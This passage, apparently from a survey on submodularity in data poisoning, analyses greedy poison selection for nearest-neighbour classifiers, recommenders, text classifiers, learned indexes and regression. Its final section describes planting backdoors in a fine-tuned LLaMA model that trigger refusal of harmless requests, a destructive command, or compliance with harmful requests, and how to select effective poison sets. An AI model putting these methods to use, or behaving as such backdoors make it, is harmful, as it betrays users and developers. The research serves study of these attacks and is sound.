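| 2 and 6 | 1 to 7 | 6 |
| 2, 3 and 6 | 1 to 7 | 6 |

Any single point between the two negatives captures half of the gap, so the candidates are equally good on their own. They differ only in how much the regions they capture overlap. The attacker gains 4 by adding the point at 3 first, 0.5 by adding it after the point at 2, and nothing by adding it after both other candidates.

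With a budget of two points, the greedy algorithm's first step is a three-way tie between 2, 3 and 6. If it picks 2 or 6, it goes on to find the best pair. If it picks 3, it adds 6 next and reaches a total of 5.5, which is 92% of the best total.

### Digits and hotel reviews

Mei and Zhu tested the attack on two data sets. In the first, a 1NN classifier used pixel distance to tell images of the digit 1, the positive class, from images of the digit 7. A random quarter of the roughly 11,000 training images became the attacker's pool. The second data set had 2,000 hotel reviews rated 1 or 2, which counted as negative, and 2,000 rated 4 or 5. A quarter of these reviews formed the pool, and the rest were split into about 2,100 for training and 900 for validation.

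The attacker could add up to 40 examples, under 1% of the training data for the digits and about 2% for the reviews. Each example counted equally toward this limit, so the 63% guarantee applies.

Mei and Zhu only plot their results, so these figures are read from their graphs. The loss is the share of validation inputs whose prediction stayed the same. It fell from 1 to about 0.96 for the digits and to about 0.86 for the reviews, so the attack changed roughly 4% and 14% of predictions. They compared it with choosing at random from the pool, and with choosing at random among candidates that changed at least one prediction. Both random methods changed far fewer predictions.

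Mei and Zhu say that the attack "greatly misled" the learner, which overstates a 4% change. But the attack could change at most about half of the predictions, because only inputs that the clean model labelled negative can change. The added examples also had far more influence than ordinary ones. With about 8,250 stored digits and 2,000 validation digits, a stored digit determines 0.24 validation predictions on average, while each added digit changed about two. For the reviews, the figures are about 0.4 and three.

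The effect on new inputs would probably be somewhat smaller, because Mei and Zhu measured the loss on the same validation set the attacker used to choose the examples. The loss counts every changed prediction, including any that correct a mistake, so it isn't an error rate. Greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the largest possible effect, so no 40 examples from the pool could have changed more than about 6% of the digit predictions or 22% of the review predictions.

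All 40 chosen digits were really 7s, although the pool also contained 1s. The chosen reviews were likewise negative reviews falsely labelled positive. This attack therefore requires control over labels.

Mei and Zhu plotted the images in two dimensions and found that the chosen sevens formed what they call a loose cover of all the sevens. They explain this as a compromise between sparse and dense regions. A seven added in a sparse region can cause few misclassifications because few images lie near it. In a very dense region, the training set already contains many correctly labelled sevens, so an added one is the nearest neighbour of few inputs.

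The line example shows the same compromise. A single added point captures half the gap between two negatives, so its value is half the gap's length times the density of future inputs there. If the training examples and future inputs come from the same distribution, the gaps are narrowest where inputs are most common, so the two factors roughly offset each other. A second point near the first would capture mostly the same inputs, so the chosen points stay apart. The reviews showed a similar pattern when Mei and Zhu plotted them by their proportions of positive and negative words.

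### Other changes to the same learner

The union argument works for adding examples with a single label. Other changes to a 1NN learner's data produce different kinds of objective.

Label flipping is simpler, because flipping an example's label changes predictions only for the inputs whose nearest neighbour is that example. These sets of inputs don't overlap, so the objective is modular. If only the number of flips is limited, the attacker can flip the labels of the examples that are the nearest neighbour of the most inputs.

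Removals can be complementary. Suppose an input is at 0, with negatives at 1 and 2 and a positive at 3. Removing one negative does not change the prediction, because the other is still closer than the positive, but removing both does.

Adding examples with both labels breaks submodularity too. Suppose the nearest stored example to an input at 5 is a negative at 0. Adding a positive at 8 makes the prediction positive, then adding a negative at 7 makes it negative, and then adding a positive at 6 makes it positive again. The point at 6 would not have changed the prediction if it had been added right after the point at 8, so its gain is higher when the set also contains the point at 7, which submodularity forbids.

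### Three neighbours instead of one

Many nearest-neighbour classifiers take a majority vote among several stored examples. With three neighbours, the attack that adds positive examples is no longer submodular. Suppose an input's nearest examples are negatives at distances 3, 4 and 5, and the attacker can add positives at distances 1 and 2. Adding either one leaves two negatives among the three nearest, so the prediction stays negative. Adding both gives the positives a majority and changes the prediction, so each poisoned example has an effect only when the other is present.

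A three-neighbour classifier labels an input positive exactly when its second-nearest positive example is closer than its second-nearest negative example. Some inputs labelled negative already have one positive example closer than their second-nearest negative. One added positive example is enough to change the label of such an input, so the union argument still works for it. The other inputs labelled negative need two added examples, which makes pairs of poisons complementary.

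Greedy selection can fail badly when some examples work only in pairs. Suppose the pool contains 20 pairs and 40 other candidates. Each pair changes 100 predictions, but neither member changes any alone. Each of the other candidates changes one prediction. With a budget of 40 examples, greedy selection picks the 40 other candidates and changes 40 predictions, while the best attack picks the 20 pairs and changes 2,000. Increasing the number of predictions each pair changes makes the greedy result an arbitrarily small fraction of the best one.

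The majority vote also protects the learner. *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2020) showed that the vote provides certified robustness to poisoning without any added defence. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the resulting certificates were stronger than those of the leading certified defences at the time. Using more neighbours can therefore make an attack harder to carry out and the strongest attack harder to find.

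### Choosing representative data for honest training

Researchers also use coverage functions to choose good training data. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) uses one to decide which examples to have labelled. Its objective counts the points within a fixed radius of at least one chosen example, and greedy selection has the usual guarantee of reaching at least 63% of the maximum. The poisoning objective has the same form, except that the radius varies between inputs, because an added example captures an input only if it is closer to that input than the nearest stored negative is.

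*Submodularity in Data Subset Selection and Active Learning* (Wei, Iyer and Bilmes, 2015) shows that submodularity also arises in choosing a small training set for a nearest-neighbour classifier. A smaller set takes less memory to store and less time to search at each prediction.

The full derivation is in a dissertation by Wei (2016), *Submodular Optimization and Data Processing*. It defines the similarity w(i, s) of two examples as a constant minus their squared distance. It then assumes that the likelihood of an example depends only on the most similar chosen example of the same class, and grows exponentially with that similarity. The log-likelihood of the whole data set then contains the sum

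f(S) = Σᵢ max w(i, s), over chosen examples s with the same label as i.

The remaining terms depend only on how many examples S contains from each class. Wei fixes these counts to give S the same class proportions as the full data, so only f(S) is left to maximize.

This is a facility location function, named after the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey, still gives it as the model for selecting representative training data. It is submodular because a new example adds only the amount by which its similarity to i exceeds the best so far, and that amount never grows as more examples are chosen. An example with similarity 0.9 adds 0.3 if the best so far is 0.6, but only 0.1 if the best is 0.8.

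Coverage is the special case in which every similarity is 0 or 1. In Mei and Zhu's attack, w would be 1 if the added example is close enough to change the prediction and 0 otherwise. The attack and honest selection therefore favour similar examples. For example, a small set that represents the sevens well is useful for honest training, but labelling it as ones makes it effective poison.

The comparison fails for more than one neighbour, because Wei's version stays submodular. It adds up the similarities of the k most similar chosen examples instead of counting their votes. The first nearby example therefore raises the total immediately, whereas in the three-neighbour attack it contributes nothing until a second is added. An attacker could use such a sum as a surrogate objective and recover the greedy guarantee. But the guarantee would apply only to the sum, which the attacker could raise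 by placing single poisons near many inputs without changing any predictions.

Wei, Iyer and Bilmes also apply their functions to active learning, in which a learner asks for labels in batches. Their method keeps the unlabelled examples that the current classifier is least certain about, treats the classifier's best guesses as their labels, and chooses a representative batch from them. In tests on text and handwritten digits with four kinds of classifier, they report significant improvements over earlier methods. These results support facility location as a measure of useful training data, at least when the data are uncorrupted.

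### Fake users in a recommender system

Many other systems rely on similarity and accept outside data. *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* (2025), for example, studies attacks that add a few passages to a search collection so that they match many users' queries.

Recommender systems face a similar problem because anyone can open an account and rate items. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, study an attacker who adds fake users to promote one target item. The victim system uses matrix factorization, which learns a short list of numbers for each user and each item. To predict a rating, it multiplies the user's and item's lists entry by entry and adds the results. The system recommends to each user the N unseen items with the highest predicted ratings. The attacker wants to maximize the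 hit ratio, the share of real users whose recommendations include the target item.

Adding a fake user changes what the system learns about items, which can alter the predictions for everyone, so the attack only resembles a coverage problem in which fake users capture real ones. Fang and colleagues do not claim that the hit ratio is submodular. They call the full problem NP-hard and solve it approximately, one fake user at a time.

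Submodularity enters at an earlier stage, when the attacker decides which real users to concentrate on. Fang and colleagues select the users whose ratings have the most influence on the predictions for the target item. For each rating, they use derivatives to estimate how much those predictions would change if the system had never received it. A user's influence π(k) is the sum of these estimates over the user's ratings, and the influence of a group S is

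F(S) = Σ π(k) over k in S.

Fang and colleagues prove that F is monotone and submodular, and conclude that greedy selection reaches at least 63% of the maximum. This is correct but much weaker than it could be, because F is a sum of separate, non-negative scores and is therefore modular. Their algorithm takes the users with the highest scores, which gives the exact maximum. They also call this selection problem NP-hard, but sorting the users by score solves it.

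The real influence of a group of users may not equal the sum of their individual influences. If two users have nearly identical ratings, for example, removing one may matter little while the other remains. The method therefore solves an approximation of the real problem exactly.

The "provable performance guarantee" that Fang and colleagues list among their contributions covers only the choice of real users. The rest of the attack replaces the hit ratio with a smooth surrogate, lets ratings take fractional values, and improves them with gradient steps. The result determines which other items each fake user should rate. The attack then discards the calculated ratings for those items and draws random ones near each item's average, so that the fake users look normal.

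The attack was still effective in their experiments on Amazon music ratings and Yelp business ratings. The table gives the average hit ratio for ten random target items, with lists of ten recommendations. The percentages of fake users are relative to the number of real users.

| Real users the attack concentrates on | Music, 0.5% fake | Music, 5% fake | Yelp, 0.5% fake | Yelp, 5% fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
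| No attack | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 400 random users | 9.4% | 56.5% | 16.5% | 65.3% |
| All users | 13.6% | 58.3% | 23.0% | 68.1% |
| 400 most influential users | 15.2% | 60.2% | 22.6% | 68.1% |

Using influential users worked better than using random ones, but only slightly better than using everyone. Fang and colleagues also report that weighting every user by influence works better than selecting a subset, although it takes more computation. An attacker with enough computing power would therefore skip subset selection, which is the only step with a guarantee.

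The results also suggest that the hit ratio isn't submodular, because the gain per fake user rose before it fell. On Yelp, which had 11,534 real users, the first 35 or so fake users (0.3%) raised the hit ratio by about 0.18 percentage points each, the next 23 by about 0.70, and the 58 after that by 0.37. The music data show the same pattern. A likely reason is that an item counts only when it enters a user's top ten, so early fake users can move it up the ranking without producing any hits. The results don't prove that the hit ratio isn't submodular, because the attack doesn't choose fake users greedily from a fixed list.

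As a defence, Fang and colleagues trained a classifier to detect the fake users and removed every user it flagged. With 0.5% fake users on Yelp, this lowered the hit ratio from 22.6% to 4.7%, but with 5% fake users the hit ratio was still 45%.

### Changing words instead of training data

Submodularity can also arise in evasion attacks, which change the input to a trained model. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker who may replace a limited number of words in a document. The function f(S) is the highest wrong-label score the attacker can get by replacing words at the positions in S. It is monotone because the attacker can always leave a word unchanged.

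The classifier stays fixed, so the attacker doesn't have to predict the outcome of retraining. The objective can still be complicated, since the words interact inside the network. Lei and colleagues present two theorems that give conditions under which the objective is submodular.

One theorem concerns a recurrent network, which reads a document word by word and updates an internal state. The theorem requires the state to be a single number, the relevant weights to be positive, and the activation function that produces each new state to be increasing and concave. Such a function flattens as its input grows, so a replacement raises the final score by less if other replacements have already raised the state. Replacements therefore have diminishing returns even though the network reads the words at different times.

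The other theorem concerns a simplified convolutional network whose filters score short windows of words. The network takes each filter's highest score and adds these up with non-negative weights. Lei and colleagues assume that windows don't overlap and that no replacement lowers a filter's response. If each window contains one word and each word has one possible replacement, the objective is a sum of maxima, like facility location, and is submodular.

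As stated, however, the theorem also allows longer windows, for which it is false. One counterexample is a filter that adds the values of two words and outputs the amount by which the total exceeds 1. If replacing either word raises its value from 0 to 1, one replacement leaves the output at 0 and two raise it to 1. The replacements are complementary, like the two poisons in the three-neighbour example. Lei and colleagues' proof sketch treats the maximum of several additive functions as submodular, which is not true in general.

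The networks that Lei and colleagues tested were also more complex than either theorem allows, so the attack had no guarantee on them. The convolutional network used windows of three words, and the recurrent one had 512 hidden units. Combining word replacements with paraphrased sentences, the attack still lowered the recurrent network's accuracy from 93% to 17% on detecting fake news and from 99.7% to 31% on spam.

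They also compared ways of choosing which words to replace when attacking the convolutional network, without paraphrasing sentences. Plain greedy selection, which the 63% guarantee covers, replaces one word at a time. Their own method uses gradients to pick up to five promising words, then tries combinations of replacements. With up to 20% of words replaced, plain greedy selection succeeded on 28% of news articles, 25% of emails and 45% of Yelp reviews. Their method succeeded on 45%, 45% and 56%, and took between a fifth and a third as long.

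Lei and colleagues attribute part of the difference to dropout, which randomly switched off 5% of the network during the test and could hide the effect of a single word. Complementary words would produce the same pattern, because a method that tries several replacements together can find combinations of words that appear useless when tested individually.

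## Linear regression: greedy attacks measured against the best possible

Mei and Zhu's nearest-neighbour attack is submodular because added examples can duplicate one another's effects but not strengthen them. In linear regression, all the examples help determine the same line, and one poisoned example can make the next more effective. Regression is simple enough that researchers can sometimes compute the best possible attack and compare greedy selection with it.

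### Poisoning a learned index

A database index finds the position of a key, such as an ID number, in a sorted list. A learned index predicts the position with a model, in the simplest case a straight line that relates each key to its rank (1 for the smallest key, 2 for the next, and so on). The index then searches around the predicted position until it finds the key, so larger prediction errors make lookups slower.

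An attacker can increase the errors by inserting keys before training. In 2022 Kornaropoulos and colleagues proposed a greedy attack that repeatedly inserts whichever key raises the line's mean squared error the most. They reported that it matched a brute-force search on every data set they tried. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) examines whether the greedy attack is always optimal. It assumes that the attacker knows all the real keys and can insert a limited number of new ones, which must be whole numbers between the smallest and largest real keys, with no duplicates.

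The objective is the error of the retrained line, so this attack doesn't depend on a surrogate. A formula gives the error directly:

E = Var(ranks) − Cov(keys, ranks)² / Var(keys).

The problem is difficult because inserting a key raises the rank of every larger key by one, which moves many points at once.

Sato and colleagues proved that if any single poison raises the error, the best one sits next to a real key. As a poison moves across the gap between two neighbouring real keys, the error never rises and then falls, so its highest value is at one end of the gap. In their example with keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, the clean error is 0.128. In the gap between 19 and 32, inserting 20 raises the error to 0.154 and inserting 31 raises it to 0.204. Inserting 25 lowers it to 0.068, because the keys are then more evenly spaced. Since adding a poison can lower the error, the objective is not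 monotone and the 63% guarantee doesn't apply.

The best attack with several poisons has a similar structure, in which every poison touches a real key, either directly or through an unbroken run of other poisons. This leaves at most 91 attacks to check for two poisons and seven keys, and about 88 million for five poisons and 50 keys, so a computer can find the exact optimum.

### Two poisons that help each other

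The formula gives these errors for the seven keys:

| Inserted keys | Mean squared error | Increase over the clean error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.128 | – |
| 12 | 0.298 | 0.170 |
| 37 | 0.298 | 0.170 |
| 38 | 0.290 | 0.162 |
| 12 and 10 (greedy) | 0.560 | 0.432 |
| 37 and 38 (best pair) | 0.602 | 0.474 |

Greedy selection starts with 12, which beats 37 by less than 0.001. It then adds 10, the best key to pair with 12. It never removes a key it has chosen, so it can't reach the best pair.

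Inserting poison 38 raises the error by 0.162 on its own, but by 0.304 if poison 37 is already there. The objective is therefore not submodular. In the greedy pair, poison 10 likewise raises the error by 0.139 on its own and by 0.262 after poison 12.

This is probably because a run of consecutive keys makes the ranks climb steeply over a short distance, which a single straight line can't fit. A second poison in the same place makes the climb higher, and squared errors grow faster than the errors themselves. The best poisons therefore cluster, whereas those in the nearest-neighbour attack stayed apart.

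Changing the measure of error doesn't restore submodularity. *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) studies a line that minimizes its largest error instead of its mean squared error. For the keys 1, 15, 17, 21, 32, 37 and 39, the best pair of poisons is 33 and 34, but neither is a best single poison, so greedy selection misses this pair. The paper also proves that if duplicates were allowed, an attacker could always make an optimal attack by putting every poison on a single real key.

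### How much greedy selection loses

Sato and colleagues computed the highest possible mean squared error exactly for 3,000 small cases, each with 50 keys and up to five poisons. Greedy selection reached at least 93.3% of that error in every case.

That percentage refers to the total error, which includes the error present before the attack. The guarantees for greedy selection apply to the increase in error, and greedy selection achieves a lower percentage of the best possible increase. In the seven-key example, the greedy pair reaches 93% of the best total error but 91% of the best increase. If the best attack only doubled the clean error, a greedy attack that reached 93.3% of the best total error would reach 87% of the best increase.

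Larger cases have too many candidate attacks to check, so Sato and colleagues derived an upper bound on the error that any attack can cause. They give the attacker two extra advantages:

- The attacker may insert duplicates, including copies of real keys.
- The learner has to fix the slope of its line before the attacker chooses the poison.

For a given slope, the strongest attack then puts all the poison on one key or splits it between the smallest and largest keys. That leaves few cases to check, so an attacker or defender can compute the bound in less time than the greedy attack takes.

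In tests with 1,000 keys, greedy selection reached at least 80% of the bound, and 97% on average, so it reached at least those percentages of the optimum. Part of the gap comes from the bound itself, which was up to 9% above the true optimum in the small cases.

Sato and colleagues also used the structure of the bound to design a stronger attack. It places poison next to the smallest and largest keys and in one consecutive block somewhere between them. This attack matched the optimum in all 3,000 small cases, though they constructed other cases in which it doesn't. With 1,000 keys, it was never worse than greedy selection and caused up to about 16% more error. A faster version performs almost as well but still takes about 20 times as long as greedy selection.

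Poisoning slowed lookups much less than it raised the model's error. Poison equal to 4% of the keys raised the mean squared error by up to a factor of ten, but even 20% slowed lookups by at most a factor of 1.6. The search around the predicted position doubles its range at each step, so a much larger error takes only a few more steps to correct.

The PGM-index, a learned index with guaranteed worst-case performance, divides the keys among line segments. Each segment must keep its largest error below a fixed limit, and more segments make the index larger. The attack in *Poisoning Attacks on the PGM-index* adds groups of poison keys that make segments end early. Adding poison equal to 10% of the keys multiplied the number of segments by up to 120. An upper bound on the optimum shows that the attack achieved at least 52% of it in every case tested, a much weaker guarantee than the one for a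 single line.

### Removing examples

An attacker can also change a regression by deleting data. Statisticians study the same problem to check whether a conclusion depends on a handful of observations, because such a conclusion may not apply to other people or places. They look for the most influential set, the k examples whose removal changes a chosen result the most.

*An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) avoids trying every set by using influence functions, which estimate the effect of a single example without retraining. Each example starts with a weight of 1, and removing it lowers the weight to 0. The influence function is the derivative of the result with respect to that weight. Using it to predict the effect of removal assumes that the result keeps changing at the same rate until the weight reaches 0.

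For a line y = θx through the origin, the estimated fall in the slope from removing example i is

xᵢrᵢ / Σ x²,

where rᵢ is the residual, the amount by which yᵢ exceeds the line's prediction. Broderick and colleagues estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' estimates. This makes the objective modular, so they only have to sort the examples and take the top k.

Broderick and colleagues then repeat the analysis once without the selected examples. If the conclusion changes, they have shown that it depends on those examples; otherwise, a more influential set may still exist. In a study of small loans in Mexico, they found that removing one of about 16,500 observations changed the sign of the estimated effect on household profit. Some results in other studies held after 5% or 10% of the data was removed.

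### Why the estimates do not add up

Suppose we fit a line through the origin to four training points: (1, −1), (−1, 1), and two identical outliers at (2, 2). The slope is 6/10 = 0.6. Removing one outlier lowers it to 2/6, and removing both lowers it to −1.

| Outliers removed | Fall predicted by influence functions | Actual fall |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.32 | 1.60 |

The prediction for a single outlier is too low because removing it also makes the line more sensitive to the remaining points. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) corrects this by dividing the estimate by 1 − h, where h is the example's leverage, a measure of how strongly its position lets it affect the line. Here h = 4/10, so the corrected estimate is 0.16/0.6 ≈ 0.27, which is the correct value.

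Even exact individual effects don't add up, since twice 0.27 is only 0.53. Hu and colleagues proved that removing c identical examples has

c(1 − h) / (1 − ch)

times the effect of removing one. For the two outliers this is 1.2/0.2, or six. While one outlier remains, it still holds the line in place and hides most of the effect of removing the other. Statisticians call this masking. Hu and colleagues call the result amplification, and they also describe cancellation, in which removing a second example partly undoes the effect of removing the first. They proved that either one can make a ranking by exact individual effects select the wrong set.

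These failures also occur in realistic data. Huang, Burt and colleagues (*Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, 2024) tested whether several methods could reverse the sign of a regression coefficient by removing about 1% of the data or less, using three artificial and three real data sets. One artificial set had 1,000 points with a downward trend and ten distant points that tilted the fitted line upward. Ranking points by their individual effects selected a mixture of distant and ordinary points, and the line still sloped upward after their removal. In a set of gene measurements from 65,539 cells, removing 172 cells was enough to reverse the sign, but the same ranking failed even when it could remove about 656.

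An influence function can miss even a single outlier. Huang and colleagues added one point at (1,000,000, 1,000,000) to 1,000 ordinary points with a downward trend. The fitted line passed so close to the outlier that its residual, and therefore its estimated influence, was tiny. Removing the outlier would have changed the slope from about 1 to about −1.

### Recomputing after each removal

Greedy selection deals with much of this by removing one example, refitting the line, and recalculating the effects of the rest. Removing one outlier in the four-point example reveals the other's effect. Hu and colleagues call this the adaptive greedy algorithm, to distinguish it from ranking the examples once.

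They proved that it finds the best pair in a particular cancellation problem if the most influential single example belongs to that pair. In their experiments on linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network, it had a larger average effect than a single ranking at every set size they tested. The network took far more computation, and even with shortcuts, selecting 50 of 5,000 training images for each of 50 test images took about 28 hours.

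In the tests by Huang and colleagues, greedy selection with exact individual effects was the only method that never failed. They found that it failed only on data constructed to make it fail. With 75,000 examples and 50 features, it took 76 seconds, compared with 0.05 seconds for a single ranking. But a method only had to produce a change of sign to pass, so the tests don't show that greedy selection found the most influential set.

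Greedy selection can miss that set even with five points. Adding (1, 2.5) to the four-point example raises the fitted slope to 0.77. Greedy selection removes the new point first, because that lowers the slope by 0.17, while removing either outlier would lower it by only 0.13. It then removes one outlier and ends with a slope of 0.33. Removing both outliers would have lowered the slope to 0.17, so greedy selection achieves 72% of the largest possible fall.

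Hu and colleagues argue that the true effect of removal is unlikely to be submodular. They show that an approximation that includes interactions between pairs of examples is submodular only if no pair has a positive interaction. When errors are random and symmetric, the probability that no pair does is at most one in 1,000 for 20 examples, and this limit halves with every two more examples. The true effect is indeed not submodular in the four-point example, where removing the first outlier lowers the slope by 0.27 and then removing the second lowers it by another 1.33.

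They also conclude that finding even an approximately best set is likely to be hard. This doesn't follow, because some objectives that aren't submodular are still easy to maximize.

### Finding the best set exactly

One of these turned out to be the effect on a single regression coefficient. Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, start from an exact formula for removing a set S:

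fall in slope = (Σ xᵢrᵢ over S) / (Σ xᵢ² over the remaining examples).

The residuals come from the original line, so each sum is modular even though their ratio isn't. If some set lowers the slope by more than an amount η, then multiplying out the formula shows that its sum of xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ² exceeds η times the sum of xᵢ² over the full data. For any given η, the k examples with the highest scores therefore give the best chance of beating it. The method repeats three steps:

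1. Score each example by xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ², starting with η = 0.
2. Take the k highest scores and compute how far removing those examples would lower the slope.
3. Use that fall as the new η, and stop when the selected set no longer changes.

In the five-point example, the first scores are 1.73 for the added point and 0.91 for each outlier, so the method starts with the greedy pair, which lowers the slope by 0.44. With η = 0.44, the scores become 2.17 and 2.67, so it switches to the two outliers, which lower the slope by 0.61. Greedy selection cannot make this switch because it never drops an earlier choice. The next round selects the outliers again, and the method stops at the optimum.

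Konrad and Kuschnig proved that the method always finds the best set of size k. The method took less than 0.2 seconds to choose 100,000 examples from a million, and it usually needed about three rounds. But the proof covers only one least-squares coefficient at a time. If the regression has other features, the method first adjusts the data for them and does not redo the adjustment after removing examples. Many other models would need approximations.

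Konrad and Kuschnig compared greedy selection with the exact results on seven trials of small loans, including the one from Mexico. In two trials, removing one observation reversed the sign of the estimated effect, and removing 15 was enough in all seven. Greedy selection often came close to the largest possible effect while choosing a different set from the best one. But in the trial from Mongolia, the best set changed sharply at one set size, and greedy selection fell further short of the maximum as it removed more observations.

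Every data set has a most influential set of examples, even if nobody has tampered with it. In *Testing Most Influential Sets* (2026), Konrad and Kuschnig derive how much influence this set should have by chance, so that analysts can test whether the influence they find is excessive.

### Weak submodularity

Greedy selection did well in most of these tests even though returns can increase. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, had tried to explain a similar success in choosing which features to include in a linear regression. The quality of the fit isn't generally submodular, but greedy selection often works well. They introduced the submodularity ratio, which compares the separate gains from adding each element of S to a set L with the gain from adding all of S at once:

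γ = min (Σ f(v | L) over v in S) / (f(L ∪ S) − f(L)).

The minimum is over the relevant sets L and S. A function is submodular exactly when this ratio is never below 1. If f is monotone and γ is between 0 and 1, greedy selection of k elements reaches at least 1 − e^(−γ) times the best value.

The proof is the same as for submodular functions, except that each greedy step closes at least γ/k of the remaining gap to the optimum instead of 1/k. With γ = 0.5, the guarantee falls from 63% to 39% of the optimum. According to *On Maximizing a Weakly Submodular Function over a Matroid Constraint* (2026), Harshaw and colleagues later proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more.

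For the keys 37 and 38, the separate gains add up to 0.331 and the joint gain is 0.474, a ratio of 0.70. For the two outliers in the four-point regression, the ratio is 0.53/1.60, or one third. Even if no other sets had lower ratios, greedy selection would be guaranteed only about 50% and 28% of the best possible increase. But it achieved 91% for the index and found the best pair of points in the regression.

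The ratio can also be too low to guarantee anything useful. For c identical examples with leverage h, the formula by Hu and colleagues gives a ratio of (1 − ch)/(1 − h), which approaches zero as ch approaches 1, so no positive lower bound holds for every regression data set. In the three-neighbour attack, where some poisons work only in pairs, the ratio is zero.

Strictly, the guarantee covers neither regression problem. The removal objective, like that of the index attack, isn't monotone, because some removals raise the slope. *Weakly Submodular Function Maximization Using Local Submodularity Ratio* (2020) extends the theory to non-monotone objectives, using a randomized greedy algorithm. It also allows the ratio to vary during selection, since one bad combination of elements may never arise in the sets the algorithm visits.

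No one appears to have published a measurement of the submodularity ratio for a poisoning attack. *Humpty Dumpty* (2020), which poisons text to change the meanings a model learns for words, assumes submodularity in its proof. It acknowledges that the assumption "is not true in practice" but points to diminishing returns in its objective. A measured ratio would help show how much of the guarantee still holds.

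The ratio is difficult to measure because it is a minimum over an enormous number of pairs of sets. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) estimated it for choosing medical tests, using 200 sampled pairs and records from 300 patients. A search for tests that were especially informative together found ratios as low as 0.76. Untested pairs could have lower ratios, so a sample can show that a guarantee is weak but can't establish one.

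A limit on how much examples can increase one another's gains makes it possible to prove a lower bound on the ratio. *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026) proves such a bound for choosing ordinary training data for language models, using an objective that includes only interactions between pairs. If an example's positive interactions with the rest of any added group total at most β times its own gain, the ratio is at least 2/(2 + β). With β = 1, the ratio is at least two thirds, which guarantees that greedy selection achieves at least 49% of the best possible value when the objective is monotone. Poisoned data may not satisfy this condition, and in *Pick Your Poison* (2026), Muhamed, Diab and colleagues argue that poisons in language models can be complementary as well as redundant.

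## Fine-tuned language models: poisoned examples that work only together

In linear regression, formulas describe exactly how poisoned examples interact. For a large neural network, the only reliable way to measure the effect of a set of poisons is to train the model on them and test it, so researchers have had to look for diminishing returns by experiment.

Developers first pretrain a language model on a huge collection of text, which teaches it to predict what comes next. They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples, such as requests paired with good answers. Poisoned data at either stage can plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains the attacker's trigger. The success rate is how often the model does what the attacker wants on new inputs that contain the trigger.

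### Same number of poisons, different results

Muhamed and colleagues planted three backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct. One made the model refuse harmless requests, another made it reply with a destructive command, and the third made it agree to harmful requests. Within each comparison, they fixed the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples, and varied only which examples they poisoned from a pool of 800 or 900. The backdoors' success rate ranged from 3% to 80%.

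Randomly chosen poisoned examples usually did badly. In the refusal setting, with four poisoned examples and 200 clean ones, 82% of random sets had no success. In a test on a shopping agent, the researchers tried 750 random pairs of poisoned sessions. The median success rate was 0%, but the best pair reached 84%.

The interaction between poisoned examples is clearest in the refusal setting. The researchers selected examples greedily, fine-tuning the model separately with each possible addition at every step.

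| Poisoned examples | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Greedy selection, two examples | 0% |
| Greedy selection, three examples | 33% |
| Greedy selection, four examples | 76% |
| The four individually best examples | 49% |
| Four copies of the best example | 0% |

The fourth example added by greedy selection raised success by 43 percentage points. If the objective were submodular, that example would have raised success by at least 43 points on its own. Greedy selection began by testing every example alone, so it would almost certainly have found one that strong. But the best pair it found never worked, so the examples are complementary.

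Extra copies of the best example were redundant. Adding three had no effect, while adding three different examples brought success to 76%. The individually best examples may have reached only 49% either because they duplicate one another or because they lack the other examples they need to be effective.

Some of the complementarity may come from how Muhamed and colleagues measured success. A response counts as a success only if it contains the target text, so training can move the model towards the target before any response changes. They also measured the triggered loss, a smoother quantity that falls as the target response becomes more probable. The first two examples may have lowered this loss without producing any successes.

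### Why greedy selection still did well

Greedy selection had no guarantee here, but it performed well in all three settings:

| Method | Refusal, 4 poisons | Command, 5 poisons | Compliance, 2 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average random set | 4% | 39% | 28% |
| Best of 1,500 random sets | 39% | 76% | 52% |
| Best of 1,500 sets ranked by estimated influence | 58% | 68% | 41% |
| Greedy selection | 76% | 97% | 61% |
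| Best result from the researchers' own method | 78% | 92% | 74% |

One likely reason is that retraining at every step captured how each candidate interacted with the examples already chosen. Greedy selection also compared candidates by triggered loss, which can differ between sets that all have 0% success. If it had compared them by success alone, the early candidates in the refusal setting would probably have looked equally useless, like the pairs of poisons in the three-neighbour attack.

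The compliance result shows where greedy selection can fail. The greedy method tried every partner for its first choice and reached 61%, but another pair reached 74%. The better pair probably doesn't include the example that works best alone, as in the attack on the PGM-index.

Nobody knows the best possible result in these settings. There are about 27 billion ways to choose four examples from 900, too many to test, and the researchers had no upper bound like the one for learned indexes. Greedy selection took about 3,600 fine-tuning runs in the refusal setting, at roughly three minutes each.

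### Why influence estimates misled

Ranking examples by estimated influence takes far fewer training runs. But the best such ranking method averaged 56% across the three settings when given 1,500 runs to test its top-ranked sets. Random search did at least as well with the same number of runs.

The estimates were often wrong even about single examples. Muhamed and colleagues compared TRAK, a widely used influence estimate, with the measured effect of poisoning each example alone. TRAK's top choice was wrong in all three settings. In the compliance setting, only three of its top 100 examples were among the 100 that worked best, fewer than the 12 or 13 expected by chance. This is probably because TRAK uses gradients from one point in training, and 50 passes through the data during fine-tuning could take the model far from that point.

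Better estimates would only partly fix ranking, because ranking also ignores interactions between examples. In the refusal setting, the four individually best examples were identified through actual training runs, and they still scored 27 points below the greedy set.

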